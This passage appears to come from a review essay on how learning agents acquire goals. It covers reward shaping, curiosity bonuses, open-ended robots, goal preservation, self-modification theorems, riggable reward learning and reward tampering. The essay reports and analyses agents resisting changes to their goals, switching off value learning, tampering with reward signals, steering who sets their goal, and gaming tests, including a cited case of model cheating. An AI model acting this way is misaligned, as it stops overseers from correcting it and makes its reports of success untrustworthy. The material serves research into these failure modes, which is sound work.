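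The practical benefit therefore depends on whether faking the measurement is harder than achieving the result. A weak tutoring program can't bribe an examiner, so exam results may be an excellent reward for it. The same exam is less safe for an agent that can send messages and spend money. Several independent measurements would help, because the agent would have to fake them all. A user could compare her step count with her weight, her doctor's tests and how she feels on the stairs, but she would have to keep at least one of these out of the agent's control.

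A body seems to offer a ground that the agent cannot fake, because a robot that alters its battery gauge will still run out of power. But altering the gauge is a form of reward tampering, and it could raise the robot's reward until the power runs out. By then the robot can't learn from the mistake, so an engineer or some process of selection has to correct the next one.

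## How can self-generated motives be tied to the actions people want?

If the robot's gauges are accurate and nobody has altered them, its reward measures what its engineers intended, but the robot may still learn to pursue something else. A motive is whatever inside the robot led it to choose an action, and very different motives can lead to the same action.

### One reward history, several motives

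Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people are wrong to assume a trained agent will want reward. He holds, much as Byrnes does, that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. For example, someone who goes out for pizza to see her friends and enjoys it becomes more likely to go out with them again. She would come to care more about reward itself only if she had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be.

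Suppose the office robot earns 1 for each can it drops into a recycling bin, and every can it meets during training is red. At least three motives would earn it the same reward in training, but they lead to different behaviour afterwards:

| What the robot pursues | Red can | Green can | Red mug | A bin that counts a can whenever it shakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cans in the bin | Bins it | Bins it | Leaves it | Doesn't shake it |
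| Red things in the bin | Bins it | Leaves it | Bins it | Doesn't shake it |
| A high count | Bins it | Bins it | Leaves it | Shakes it |

Turner argues that training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward, even though training favours whatever earns the most reward. He points out that evolution favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, yet people mostly don't aim to spread their genes. He also notes that if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly as getting reward.

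This answers the objection, but it is equally a problem for anyone who expects the robot to care about cans, since the reward history doesn't favour that motive either. Turner expects agents to learn motives about things in the world before they learn any about reward, because they are already attending to those things when the reward arrives. That is plausible for a robot that only collects cans, but he concedes that broad training might lead to a different result. If an agent solves mazes and also writes sonnets, both tasks strengthen a motive to score well, while only the mazes strengthen a liking for mazes. The kind of cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol would fit a general motive to score well, though it would also fit a narrower habit of making tests pass.

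In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, which adjust the policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. In the grid planner that Sutton and colleagues built, by contrast, predicted reward does determine what the agent does. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, the essayist gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The person asking wanted proofs or experiments to settle how broad that range is. Turner and gwern may disagree more about which algorithms matter than about how any one of them works.

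Another forum essay, *Two notions of a goal*, distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that changes the agent during training. If training stops before the agent is deployed, only its target states guide it from then on. If it keeps learning, the measure of success also continues to change it. A robot that pursues red things would therefore lose that motive after encountering enough green cans, provided that it sometimes bins one and is still rewarded for doing so. But the reward can correct only the differences between its motive and what is rewarded that the robot actually encounters. If it never encounters a green can or a red mug, it could pursue red things for years without anyone noticing.

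Turner concludes that developers should stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise and instead use reward to build good ways of thinking. They would still have to decide which actions to reward, so the reward function matters as much as before, but they should choose the training situations differently. Including green cans and red mugs in training would easily separate two of the motives in the table. Separating a robot that wants cans in the bin from one that wants a high count is riskier, because the engineers would have to give the robot a chance to cheat.

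### A bonus for walking in circles

An agent that builds part of its own criterion often works for several rewards at once, such as an assigned reward for cans and one for curiosity or practice. The extra rewards could change which behaviour earns the most, even for an agent that maximised its total reward perfectly, as they did for the bicycle agent that circled its destination.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 10 for delivering a can to the recycling point, which ends the task. To speed up learning, an engineer adds 1 for every step that brings the robot closer and subtracts nothing for stepping away. Four floor squares form a block, lying 4, 3, 2 and 3 steps from the recycling point. A robot that walks round the block collects 2 on every lap. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth 50.5, while delivering the can straight away is worth 13.6.

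In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to give such hints safely, and Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend their method to curiosity. The engineer first gives each state s a potential φ(s), a number for how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Let the potential be minus the distance to the recycling point, so that it is −4 on the furthest square of the block and 0 at the recycling point itself. With a discount of 1, each step away now costs what a step closer earned:

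| Step | Original bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 3 | 1 | 1 |
| From 3 to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| From 2 to 3 | 0 | −1 |
| From 3 to 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Whole lap | 2 | 0 |

Any other loop also adds up to zero, because the robot ends with the potential it started with. With a discount below 1, a single lap no longer comes to exactly zero, but nearly everything still cancels when the robot adds up its discounted bonuses:

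(γφ₁ − φ₀) + γ(γφ₂ − φ₁) + γ²(γφ₃ − φ₂) + … = γᵀφ_T − φ₀

Here φ₀ is the potential at the start and φ_T is the potential after T steps. If the robot circles forever, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. If it delivers the can, the term is zero because the potential is zero at the recycling point. Either way, a robot that starts 4 steps away collects bonuses worth exactly 4. Delivering the can is now worth 13.7 and circling is worth 4, so the robot has no reason to circle.

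The cancellation needs care when a task can end in different places. If the robot's shift stops after a fixed number of steps, the leftover term depends on where the robot is standing, so the robot may abandon useful work to finish near the recycling point. Engineers can prevent this by setting the potential to zero wherever the shift ends.

### Bonuses for what an agent has learned

A potential that depends only on the robot's position can't reward curiosity, because how much there is to learn from a room depends on what the robot already knows. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let the potential depend on the agent's whole history h, everything it has observed and done so far:

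F = γφ(new history) − φ(old history)

One approach treats learning as a decision problem called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the agent's state includes its knowledge as well as its surroundings. The value of a state has two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent could expect from its present position if it had learned nothing, and the value of information is what its knowledge adds. Suppose a robot in the corridor can expect 6 points without knowing what is in the meeting room, and 8 once it knows the room has no cans. Checking the room was then worth 2, although the robot found nothing there. Watching television static would be worth 0, however surprising the images, because it would not increase the points the robot can expect.

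This explains why some intrinsic rewards mislead agents. A reward for prediction error, for example, can keep an agent watching static, because static stays unpredictable. A reward for avoiding surprise makes sense in a dangerous place, where unpredictable things tend to be harmful, but in a safe place it can leave an agent staring at a wall.

One of two theorems that Lidayan and colleagues prove concerns programs that train learning rules, as the discovery process for DiscoRL did. If the added reward has the potential-based form, the learning rule that does best with it also does best without it. For any added reward of another form, this fails on at least one problem.

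They tested this with two levers, one that paid out 10% of the time and another that paid out 90%. Each learner had ten pulls and didn't know which lever was which. At first the program produced learners that switched levers too much, so the researchers gave it a hint based on how often a learner had pulled the lever that paid out first. When the hint was used as a plain reward, it taught learners to stay with that lever even when it was the bad one and had paid out by luck. The program found the best strategy sooner when the hint was used as a potential instead, and the hint did no lasting harm.

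The other theorem concerns an ordinary agent learning a policy. It also requires that the potential have an upper limit and never fall during training. One example is the number of different places the robot has visited, which can't go down and is limited because the building has finitely many rooms. Each large rise uses up some of the distance to the limit, so only a finite number can occur. After the last one, no policy can gain much from the bonus, so the policy that earns the most total reward must be almost as good at the real task as the best policy for that task.

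Lidayan and colleagues gave an agent 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, and used the number of levers tried as the potential. With their discount of 0.9, an agent that has tried 40 levers gets a bonus of 0.9 × 41 − 40 = −3.1 for trying a new one and 0.9 × 40 − 40 = −4 for repeating an old one. Once it has tried all 100, every pull gets a bonus of 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10, so the bonus no longer favours any lever. The agent tried more levers than an agent without the bonus and still settled on the right lever. When the researchers instead rewarded variety in its last ten pulls, it kept leaving the right lever to pull others.

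A harder test used *Mountain Car*, in which a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up to a flag and has to build up speed by first climbing the opposite slope. The car loses a point at every step until it reaches the flag. The researchers compared three ways of encouraging it to climb:

| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance from the bottom of the valley, as a plain reward | The car went further early on, then learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting |
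| The same distance, as a potential | The best policy stayed the same, but learning was no faster |
| Furthest distance reached so far in training, smoothed, as a potential | The car learned to reach the flag sooner and did not exploit the bonus |

The middle row shows that a safe bonus can also be useless. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the car soon lost the bonus it had gained, because it had to roll back down after each climb. A bonus based on the furthest distance reached so far doesn't penalise rolling back, because that distance never falls.

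Prediction error doesn't qualify as it stands, because it goes up and down. Lidayan and colleagues propose splitting it into two potentials. The first would use a fixed model's error to direct the agent towards unfamiliar states. The second would be the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached on a fixed set of examples. Watching static could not raise that accuracy indefinitely, so the agent would have no lasting reason to keep watching. They describe converting such rewards as simple but manual, so a person still has to decide what counts as having learned something.

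### What the guarantees leave out

Both guarantees stop curiosity from overriding the assigned reward, whatever that reward is, but the reward has to come from somewhere else. If the kitchen robot's reward favours getting rid of the family, a safe curiosity bonus will leave that policy optimal. If an agent has no assigned reward, as in Burda and colleagues' experiments, every policy is equally good at the real task, so the theorems can't rule any of them out.

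For ordinary agents, the theorem also guarantees only that the bonus will eventually stop mattering, not when. The number of different ways the robot has seen a plate break could meet both conditions, since it never falls and presumably has a limit. The bonus would eventually stop motivating the robot, but by then it might have broken all the family's plates. Engineers who care what happens during learning need limits on the robot's actions as well as a safe bonus.

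The theorems also do not guarantee that an agent's motives will match its reward. They establish which policy earns the most reward, but an agent may not reach that policy, or may reach it with a motive that produces different behaviour in a new situation.

### Purposes, desires and state-goals

A family that buys a household robot may not yet know which jobs it will want done. It would help if the robot had already practised, but a robot that sets its own goals could spend months on things nobody will ask for. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, offer a framework for directing this practice. They use "open-ended learning" to mean learning that continues without a set task. Researchers usually evaluate it by letting the robot explore freely and then testing it on goals drawn from everything it could do in that environment. In a real house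 that range is practically unlimited, so the robot learns a little about everything and not enough about what its users need.

The framework distinguishes three levels:

- A purpose is what a person wants from the robot, for example "fruit sorted into different containers".
- A desire is the robot's internal version of an objective. Baldassarre and colleagues call it a need if a designer built it in, such as keeping the battery charged, and a mission if the robot learned it.
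- A state-goal is a set of actual states in one particular place that satisfy the purpose or the desire, such as apples in this bowl and pears in that basket.

Purposes and desires are meant to apply anywhere, while state-goals differ from house to house. The family perceives a house through eyes and the robot through cameras, so their representations of success can't be compared directly. Baldassarre and colleagues therefore compare the states themselves. A desire matches a purpose when both pick out the same state-goals in every place.

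Each purpose has a utility function, which gives possible outcomes a number, for example between 0 and 1. A mission m takes its utility from the purpose through an alignment function f, which links each outcome as the robot represents it to an outcome as the user represents it:

utility of m to the robot = utility of f(m) to the user

This defines a well-aligned mission but doesn't explain how the robot could learn f. Baldassarre and colleagues call this problem the alignment problem between purposes and desires. In their example, a new robot starts with an empty mission, and its user can say "Robot: well done!" when it succeeds.

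Suppose the family praises the robot whenever it has put apples in a bowl and pears in a basket. The robot might conclude that any container will do:

| State of the kitchen | Utility to the family | Utility to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Apples in a bowl, pears in a basket | 1 | 1 |
| Apples and pears mixed in one bowl | 0 | 0 |
| Apples in a bowl, pears in the rubbish bin | 0 | 1 |

The praise so far is consistent with both versions of the mission, just as the reward for red cans was consistent with several motives. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest measuring how much the two sets of state-goals overlap, perhaps giving more weight to high-utility states. That would be useful, but someone would have to think of including the rubbish bin in the measurement.

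Now suppose the family corrects the mistake and takes the robot to a holiday flat, where there are bananas, oranges and two yellow boxes. The mission is now right, but the robot still faces the grounding problem of finding out which states of the flat would satisfy it. The robot explores, stores high-utility states as goals for this flat, and uses their utility as a reward for learning the skills needed to reach them. It may also have to learn skills that the mission doesn't mention, such as opening the door to the room where the fruit is. An alignment failure may lead the robot to do the wrong job very well, but a robot that fails at grounding, for example by not recognising the boxes as containers, will leave the fruit where it is.

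The robot also has other desires, so it needs a way to choose between them. One method multiplies the utility of each desire by a priority. In the scenario, the utility of charging is 1 minus the battery level, so a robot with 30% charge gets 0.7 for reaching its charger. Suppose sorted fruit has a utility of 1. If charging has a priority of 2 and sorting has a priority of 1, the robot charges whenever its battery is below half. If the priorities are swapped, charging scores at most 1 and sorting scores 2, so a robot that doesn't look ahead will sort fruit until its battery runs out.

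Baldassarre and colleagues also describe a strict order, in which the robot must fully satisfy some desires before others have any influence. They recommend this for safety, so that the robot never accepts injuring a person in exchange for better-sorted fruit. A strict order would work poorly for charging the battery, because a robot that had to be fully charged before doing anything else would rarely leave the charger. When circumstances change, Baldassarre and colleagues advise changing the priorities and leaving the utilities alone. The family could give the mission a low priority at night without reteaching the robot what sorted fruit is. Silver and Sutton's user-guided reward would instead incorporate such changes into one learned function, where they might be harder to find and reverse.

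The robot in this framework acquires much of its criterion by learning its missions and discovering its own goals. It may even create its own missions as means to other desires, though Baldassarre and colleagues note that this would take powerful algorithms. But they say that learning a mission needs guidance from a criterion that a designer built in, either as an explicit need or as part of the learning mechanism. This is consistent with the regress argument, since the robot has to treat "well done" as good before it can learn from hearing it.

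### A test with coloured cubes

The kitchen scenario is hypothetical, but Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested part of the framework in a simulator. A robot arm stood on a table with two boxes and three cubes, one red, one green and one blue. The user told it, for example, "Learn to manipulate blue objects". A vision program listed the objects on the table, and a language model chose those that were relevant. The arm then started near a relevant object and explored for a reward with three equal parts:

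1. novelty, which the robot measured by how much several of its predictive models disagreed
2. a bonus for being within 15 centimetres of a relevant object
3. a bonus for lifting that object at least 5 centimetres

Neither bonus is potential-based, so a robot that maximised the total might hold up the blue cube indefinitely. The design limits this risk by using the reward only for exploration. A separate policy learns from the recorded experience to reach whatever goal the user later shows it in a picture. The bonuses therefore affect what the robot practises but don't count towards success at the final task, much as OaK uses its bonuses only to train options.

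Cartoni and colleagues tested the robot on 24 goals, including pushing the green and blue cubes and placing them in boxes. They compared it with LEXA, the curious agent they had built it on, and with their own version of ALAN, a later system whose code wasn't available. The robot with a purpose did better on goals that involved the relevant cube and somewhat worse on goals that involved the other one. It also learned to pick up the relevant cube and place it in a box, which the other two systems never began to learn.

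These results show that a short instruction can steer an agent's self-directed practice, but that the focus has a drawback. The evidence is thin, with three training runs for most conditions. The comparison also changes two things at once, because only the robot with a purpose received a bonus for lifting, which is most of what picking up a cube requires. A robot with the same bonus for all three cubes would have shown how much of the gain came from focusing. "Blue objects" is also an easy purpose to interpret, so it tests whether the robot can concentrate on the right things but hardly tests whether it has understood what someone wants done with them.

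### Is full alignment impossible?

Duro and a number of European colleagues have since taken a more pessimistic view of such robots. Their October 2026 preprint, *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), argues that fully aligning open-ended learners with human values is impossible both in theory and in practice. Developers could try to build robots that are moral agents in their own right, but nobody knows how, and such robots might not share our values anyway. The alternative is to give robots a set of values, but the preprint describes four difficulties with this. Whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone. A short list leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. Values change over time. Finally, it may not be possible to teach a machine the full complexity of human values, including all the background assumptions and exceptions.

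These are good reasons to expect mistakes, but most describe what might go wrong, which doesn't prove that something always will. The strongest case for impossibility comes from disagreement. If one parent wants the fruit in the fridge and the other wants it on the table, no robot can satisfy both, but neither could a human housekeeper. Once the family agrees on a purpose, it still has to be taught to the robot and kept up to date. Van Lier and colleagues question whether anyone can do this completely, but don't show that nobody can.

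The four difficulties also have little to do with open-ended learning, since they would apply to a robot with a fixed list of rules. Open-ended learners are special because their developers can't foresee what they will learn, as van Lier and colleagues point out earlier in the paper. This supports the weaker claim that even if a robot were fully aligned, its developers could not establish this before it went to work. That claim is much easier to defend, and it is enough for the rest of their argument, which is about how to handle the remaining risk.

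### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

Their comparison is with a playground. Children will fall however well someone designs it, so the designer keeps the climbing frames low and the ground soft. Van Lier and colleagues object to simply making a robot as well aligned as possible, because even a very closely aligned robot might learn something unacceptable. They call the remaining risk acceptable only if it meets three conditions:

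- It is limited. There are credible limits on the harm, taking into account how likely, severe and reversible it is, who is exposed, and whether small risks could add up.
- It is justified. It matters who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress.
- The assessment can change when new risks appear.

A fruit-sorting robot that sometimes bruises a pear would probably be acceptable, but a household robot that leaves a knife within a toddler's reach would not be, even if it did so very rarely. The family's consent would not be enough if the danger fell mainly on a cleaner who had no say in buying the robot. A family that had judged the robot safe would also have to reassess it when a baby learned to crawl.

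There is some tension in the condition about limits, because van Lier and colleagues reject planning from scenarios partly on the grounds that nobody knows how probable the scenarios are, yet want likelihood to count in the assessment. The best way out is to limit severity directly. A robot with a weak grip and no access to the knife drawer can't do much damage with its grip or with knives, whatever it learns. Van Lier and colleagues recommend something similar when they compare robots with animals. People can't predict exactly what a dog will do, but they know roughly what its body and surroundings allow, and they adjust their behaviour accordingly.

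They propose introducing robots in four stages:

1. Developers make the robot reliable and give it a form that suggests what it can really do, for example by removing eyes that can't see.
2. A group of experts decides which settings and roles suit it, and under what conditions.
3. An organisation such as a museum or hospital lets it learn under supervision, widens its role step by step and phases out unwanted behaviour.
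4. Private users get the robot, but it can learn only within an "authorized envelope" of behaviour drawn up in the previous stage. Some robots might require a licence, as some exotic pets do.

This has an advantage over relying on a family's praise alone to correct the robot, because hospital supervisors could notice pears in the rubbish bin before the robot reached anyone's home. But working in a hospital ward would not prepare the robot well for a house with a parakeet. The envelope would also have to describe acceptable behaviour in general terms, so engineers would face the same difficulty as when they tried to list everything a kitchen robot must not do. If they made the envelope narrow, the robot would lose much of the freedom that made open-ended learning attractive.

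Van Lier and colleagues report no trials of the framework. They leave open who would oversee the stages, what laws would enforce them, and how the approach would apply to systems without a body, such as those built on language models. The last gap is serious because their best method for limiting harm relies on knowing what a body can and can't do. A software agent with internet access has no physical limitation, such as a weak grip, to restrict the harm it can do. They also assume at every stage that people can still stop the system or change what it is allowed to learn.

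## Would an agent keep, corrupt or abandon the criterion it has?

People may find it hard to change what a system is allowed to learn if the system has reasons to stop them. A robot that plans ahead might foresee a change to its goal and resist it. It might also change its own goal, or keep the goal but tamper with the signal that measures its performance.

### Why an agent might protect its goal

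Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems will tend to preserve their goals unless something counteracts the tendency. Bostrom (2012) similarly argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its present goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has it later.

A robot whose only final goal is to collect cans might expect to collect 50 a week. If its engineers gave it the goal of collecting mugs instead, it would pick up perhaps five cans a week by accident. The robot compares these futures before the change, when it still counts only cans, so it prefers to keep its current goal. It would pursue mugs just as strongly after the change, but that doesn't affect its choice.

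The argument applies only to final goals. The robot will drop a subgoal such as reaching the kitchen as soon as it learns that the cans are elsewhere. Bostrom suggests that keeping a final goal may matter even more than survival to a software agent, because a program that can copy itself has little need to preserve any particular copy as long as some copy still pursues the goal.

Bostrom also describes four situations in which an agent may change its final goals on purpose. Other agents that can read its goals may refuse to make deals with it unless it values keeping its promises. Other agents may also have preferences about its goals that it wants to satisfy or frustrate. It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates. Finally, storing part of its goal may use more resources than that part is worth, because the situations it covers hardly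 ever arise.

In all four cases the agent's present goals give it a reason to make the change. The same was true of the robot that gave up its can count because it collected more cans under a tidiness reward. So the argument shows only that a rational agent won't change its final goal unless the change looks worthwhile by the goal it already has.

### Must an agent have a fixed goal?

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) rejects even this weaker conclusion in *Fully Autonomous AI*. Engineers, he notes, call a machine autonomous when it can pursue a given goal without human guidance, while philosophers usually mean something stronger, which Kant called the capacity to "give oneself the law". Totschnig argues that a general AI could have this stronger autonomy and may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. He explains in an extended abstract of the article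 that he means nobody can rule this out, not that anyone could build such a system today.

Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, replies to Totschnig from the perspective of computer science and sets out more of his reasoning. Totschnig argues that a superintelligent system with the goal of making paper clips would have to understand what a paper clip is. He finds it hard to imagine that something so intelligent could never revise this concept, for example to take account of what paper clips are for. He thinks the system's values, which he regards as more basic than its goals, would guide the revision.

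Dennis also finds such a rigid superintelligence hard to imagine, but doubts that this makes it impossible. Even a system that revises its idea of a paper clip may still be pursuing the same goal, though it behaves differently, like the diamond-maximising agent that learned about quarks. If the system uses its values to decide which goals to keep, then those values are its criterion, and the regress argument applies to them instead.

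Dennis imagines a system whose top-level function is to serve humanity and which makes paper clips only until there are enough. She expects Totschnig to object that the top-level function is still fixed, but she doubts that this makes the system less than fully autonomous. Most people who watched it take up and drop projects would probably call it autonomous.

She nevertheless agrees with Totschnig that people are likely to build systems that change their utility functions, because real systems reason imperfectly. An agent with little time may take the first action that seems good enough, and one that dislikes risk may reject the action with the highest expected score. An agent's model of the world is also bound to contain mistakes, so the agent might change its own utility function without having foreseen that it would.

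Critics of the goal-preservation argument also ask about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), "why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?" The argument doesn't justify this assumption, because it starts with an agent that already has a final goal and plans accordingly. Dennis mentions systems that select one goal after another and have no final goal. Bostrom himself observes that people often seem content to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are.

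A defender could reply that an agent with conflicting motives will waste effort until it resolves the conflict, and will then have consistent goals to protect. That is plausible, but resolving the conflict would itself change the agent's goals, and the argument gives no way to predict what they would become.

### The self-modification theorem

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out exactly when the goal-preservation argument holds for agents that do maximise a utility function. In their model, one part of each action affects the world and the other selects the utility function the agent will use from the next step onwards. The agent may select any utility function at any time.

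One of their examples is a program that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1, the maximum, whatever happens. Whether it does so depends on how it values the future. Suppose proper play earns an average utility of 0.5 per step and the discount is 0.9, so that continuing to play is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. After typing the command, the program would play carelessly, which is worth only 0.1 per step by its original standard. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent:

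| Agent | Standard it applies to the future | How it expects to play after the command | Value of typing the command | Value of playing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | As well as now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present one | Carelessly | 1 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might type the command or damage its own circuits. Only the realistic agent reliably keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function.

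The proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the agent's current policy is the best one by its original utility function, and the agent is considering a replacement that would act worse after some possible observation. Choosing that replacement would lower the agent's expected utility, so an agent following the best policy won't choose it. The same reasoning applies to each policy that follows. A later policy may still act badly in situations the agent never reaches.

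Bill Hibbard had proved an earlier version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assuming that an agent modifies itself only when it expects a definite improvement. Under that assumption, even the ignorant agent would be safe, because it sees no advantage in typing the command. Everitt and colleagues dropped the assumption and showed that a realistic agent is safe however it chooses between equally good options.

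The theorem assumes that changing the utility function has no direct effect on what the agent observes or on the utility it receives. Several of Bostrom's exceptions break this assumption, so they are consistent with the theorem. If other agents can read an agent's goals and respond to them, changing those goals affects what it later observes. If an agent has preferences about its own goals, changing them affects its utility directly.

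"Harmless" here means harmless by the utility function the agent started with, so the theorem is reassuring only if that function is correct and complete. If the designers made a mistake in it, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they intended the agent to keep learning what to value, it may switch the learning off, because it judges the future by its present values and expects a better outcome if they stay the same. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility.

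### Small errors that grow

A realistic agent must also choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examine an agent that may choose any action whose value is within a small margin ε (epsilon) of the best. Without self-modification, it never falls more than ε short of the best future available to it. If it can modify itself, the loss that it faces at step t, measured from that step onwards, can be as large as

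ε / γᵗ⁻¹

up to the most that there is to lose, which is 1/(1 − γ). With a margin of 0.01 and a discount of 0.9, the worst case grows like this:

| Step | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

The growth comes from discounting. At the first step, losing 1 point 44 steps later counts as a loss of only 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.0097, which is within the 0.01 margin. The agent may therefore accept a modification that makes it lose a whole point at step 45. An agent that couldn't modify itself would choose again at step 45, to within 0.01 of the best option.

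Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. For example, an agent whose utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step can lose up to 0.2, a limit that stays the same over time. Such an agent picks the best action by its own nearly correct standard, so it has no reason to adopt a worse standard.

This partly answers Dennis, who expected imperfect models to undermine goal preservation. But the agents in this analysis, like those in Everitt and colleagues' model, know what each self-modification will do, so neither result covers an agent that changes its goal by accident.

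Tětek and colleagues calculate worst cases and acknowledge that a real agent may do much better. They also assume that the agent can rewrite any part of itself and that nobody can correct it. Their result is a good reason not to assume that an almost rational agent is nearly safe, but it doesn't predict how fast a real agent would drift.

### An agent that picks its own adviser

An agent that is still learning its criterion can influence it without rewriting any code. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. Suppose a new household robot doesn't know whether the family wants it to sweep the floors, which is easy and worth 10, or clean the windows, which is hard and worth 3. It will ask one person and adopt whichever goal that person names. The son names sweeping with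 a probability of 0.9, and the mother names it with a probability of 0.2. The robot's expected scores are

asking the son: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3

asking the mother: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4

So the robot asks the son. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable when the agent's choices can change which reward function it should expect to end up with. The robot has in effect chosen its own goal, but it chose the one that makes a high score easy, regardless of what is worth doing in the house.

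Armstrong and colleagues show how strange the behaviour can become in a small grid world, where a child asks its parents which career to pursue. Reaching the money is worth 10 under the banker reward, and reaching a stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward. Each turn subtracts 0.1 under both. Until the child asks, its reward is an equal mixture of the two.

In one test, the child knows that the mother always answers "banker" and the father always answers "doctor". It still walks to the mother before fetching the money, because the banker reward takes effect only when she names it. The trip takes five turns and scores 9.5 by that reward, while going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. In another test, both parents would answer "doctor", so the child asks neither. It takes the money and scores 4.9 by its mixed reward. By the doctor reward, which either parent would have confirmed,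 it scores −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9.

Walking to the mother scores lower under both rewards than going straight to the money. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce this kind of waste under some relabelling of its rewards.

They call a process unriggable if the agent's choices don't affect the average result, but an agent can still manipulate such a process. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the average is the same. But the agent will make the swap because it can then earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

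### Making the goal a fact to discover

The stronger requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable. The right reward function then depends only on facts that the agent cannot change, and everything it hears is just evidence about those facts. For example, the engineers could define the robot's goal as whatever the mother would have said if the robot had never been switched on. There is then a 20% chance that the goal is sweeping, whatever the robot does. If the wrong job earns nothing and the son's answer reveals nothing about the mother's, the expected scores become:

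| What the robot does | Goal is whatever the chosen adviser says | Goal is what the mother would have said |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the son and obeys him | 9.3 | 2.04 |
| Asks the mother and obeys her | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The 2.04 is the value of sweeping when both would name sweeping (0.9 × 0.2 × 10) plus the value of cleaning windows when both would name windows (0.1 × 0.8 × 3). The robot no longer gains by choosing a convenient adviser.

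Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the method with an envelope. An agent that must maximise the reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write that reward itself. If the instruction refers instead to the reward that someone would have written if nobody had turned the agent on, the agent learns nothing about its goal from a message it wrote itself.

For this protection to work, the engineers have to define "ask" and "mother" precisely enough for a machine, and decide in advance whose answer counts. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. So the engineers must give up some of the freedom to correct the robot as they go, which was the main reason for letting it learn its reward gradually. For instance, if the mother changes her mind because of something the robot did, the robot may ignore her,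 since she wouldn't have changed it otherwise.

An uninfluenceable process also leaves less for the agent to build, because the agent discovers its criterion without helping to choose it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable and easier to modify.

### Tampering with the reward

An agent with a settled goal may still interfere with the process that reports its success. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this reward tampering and distinguishes it from reward hacking in general, because an agent can exploit a badly written reward without touching the process that produces it. The paper divides tampering into two kinds. In the first, an agent changes the reward function, much as rats in a 1954 experiment pressed a lever that stimulated the pleasure centre of their brains,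 and forgot to eat and sleep. In the second, it falsifies the information that the reward function receives. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug that makes its GPS report that it has arrived, and stop driving.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first kind with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward at each step is

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

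The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the diamond weight d should be 1 and the rock weight r should be −1. By mistake, the agent starts with a reward for rocks instead of diamonds. Walking past the user corrects both weights, and stepping on either of two special squares switches one weight between −1 and 1. An ordinary agent sets both weights to 1 and collects everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it receives 2, although the intended reward is 0.

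Their main remedy, which goes back to a proposal by Schmidhuber, is to have the agent judge every plan by the reward function it has now. If d is currently −1, a plan to switch it to 1 and fetch a diamond still counts as a loss of 1. What the agent does about the user then depends on whether it takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behaviour:

| How the agent plans | What it does | What it collects |
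|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes the weights | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current reward and foresees how a change would affect its behaviour | Avoids the user and the special squares | Rocks |
| Uses its current reward and plans as if it would always follow it | Doesn't avoid the user or change the weights | Diamonds |
| Tries to learn the intended reward from a user it knows to be trustworthy | Goes to the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

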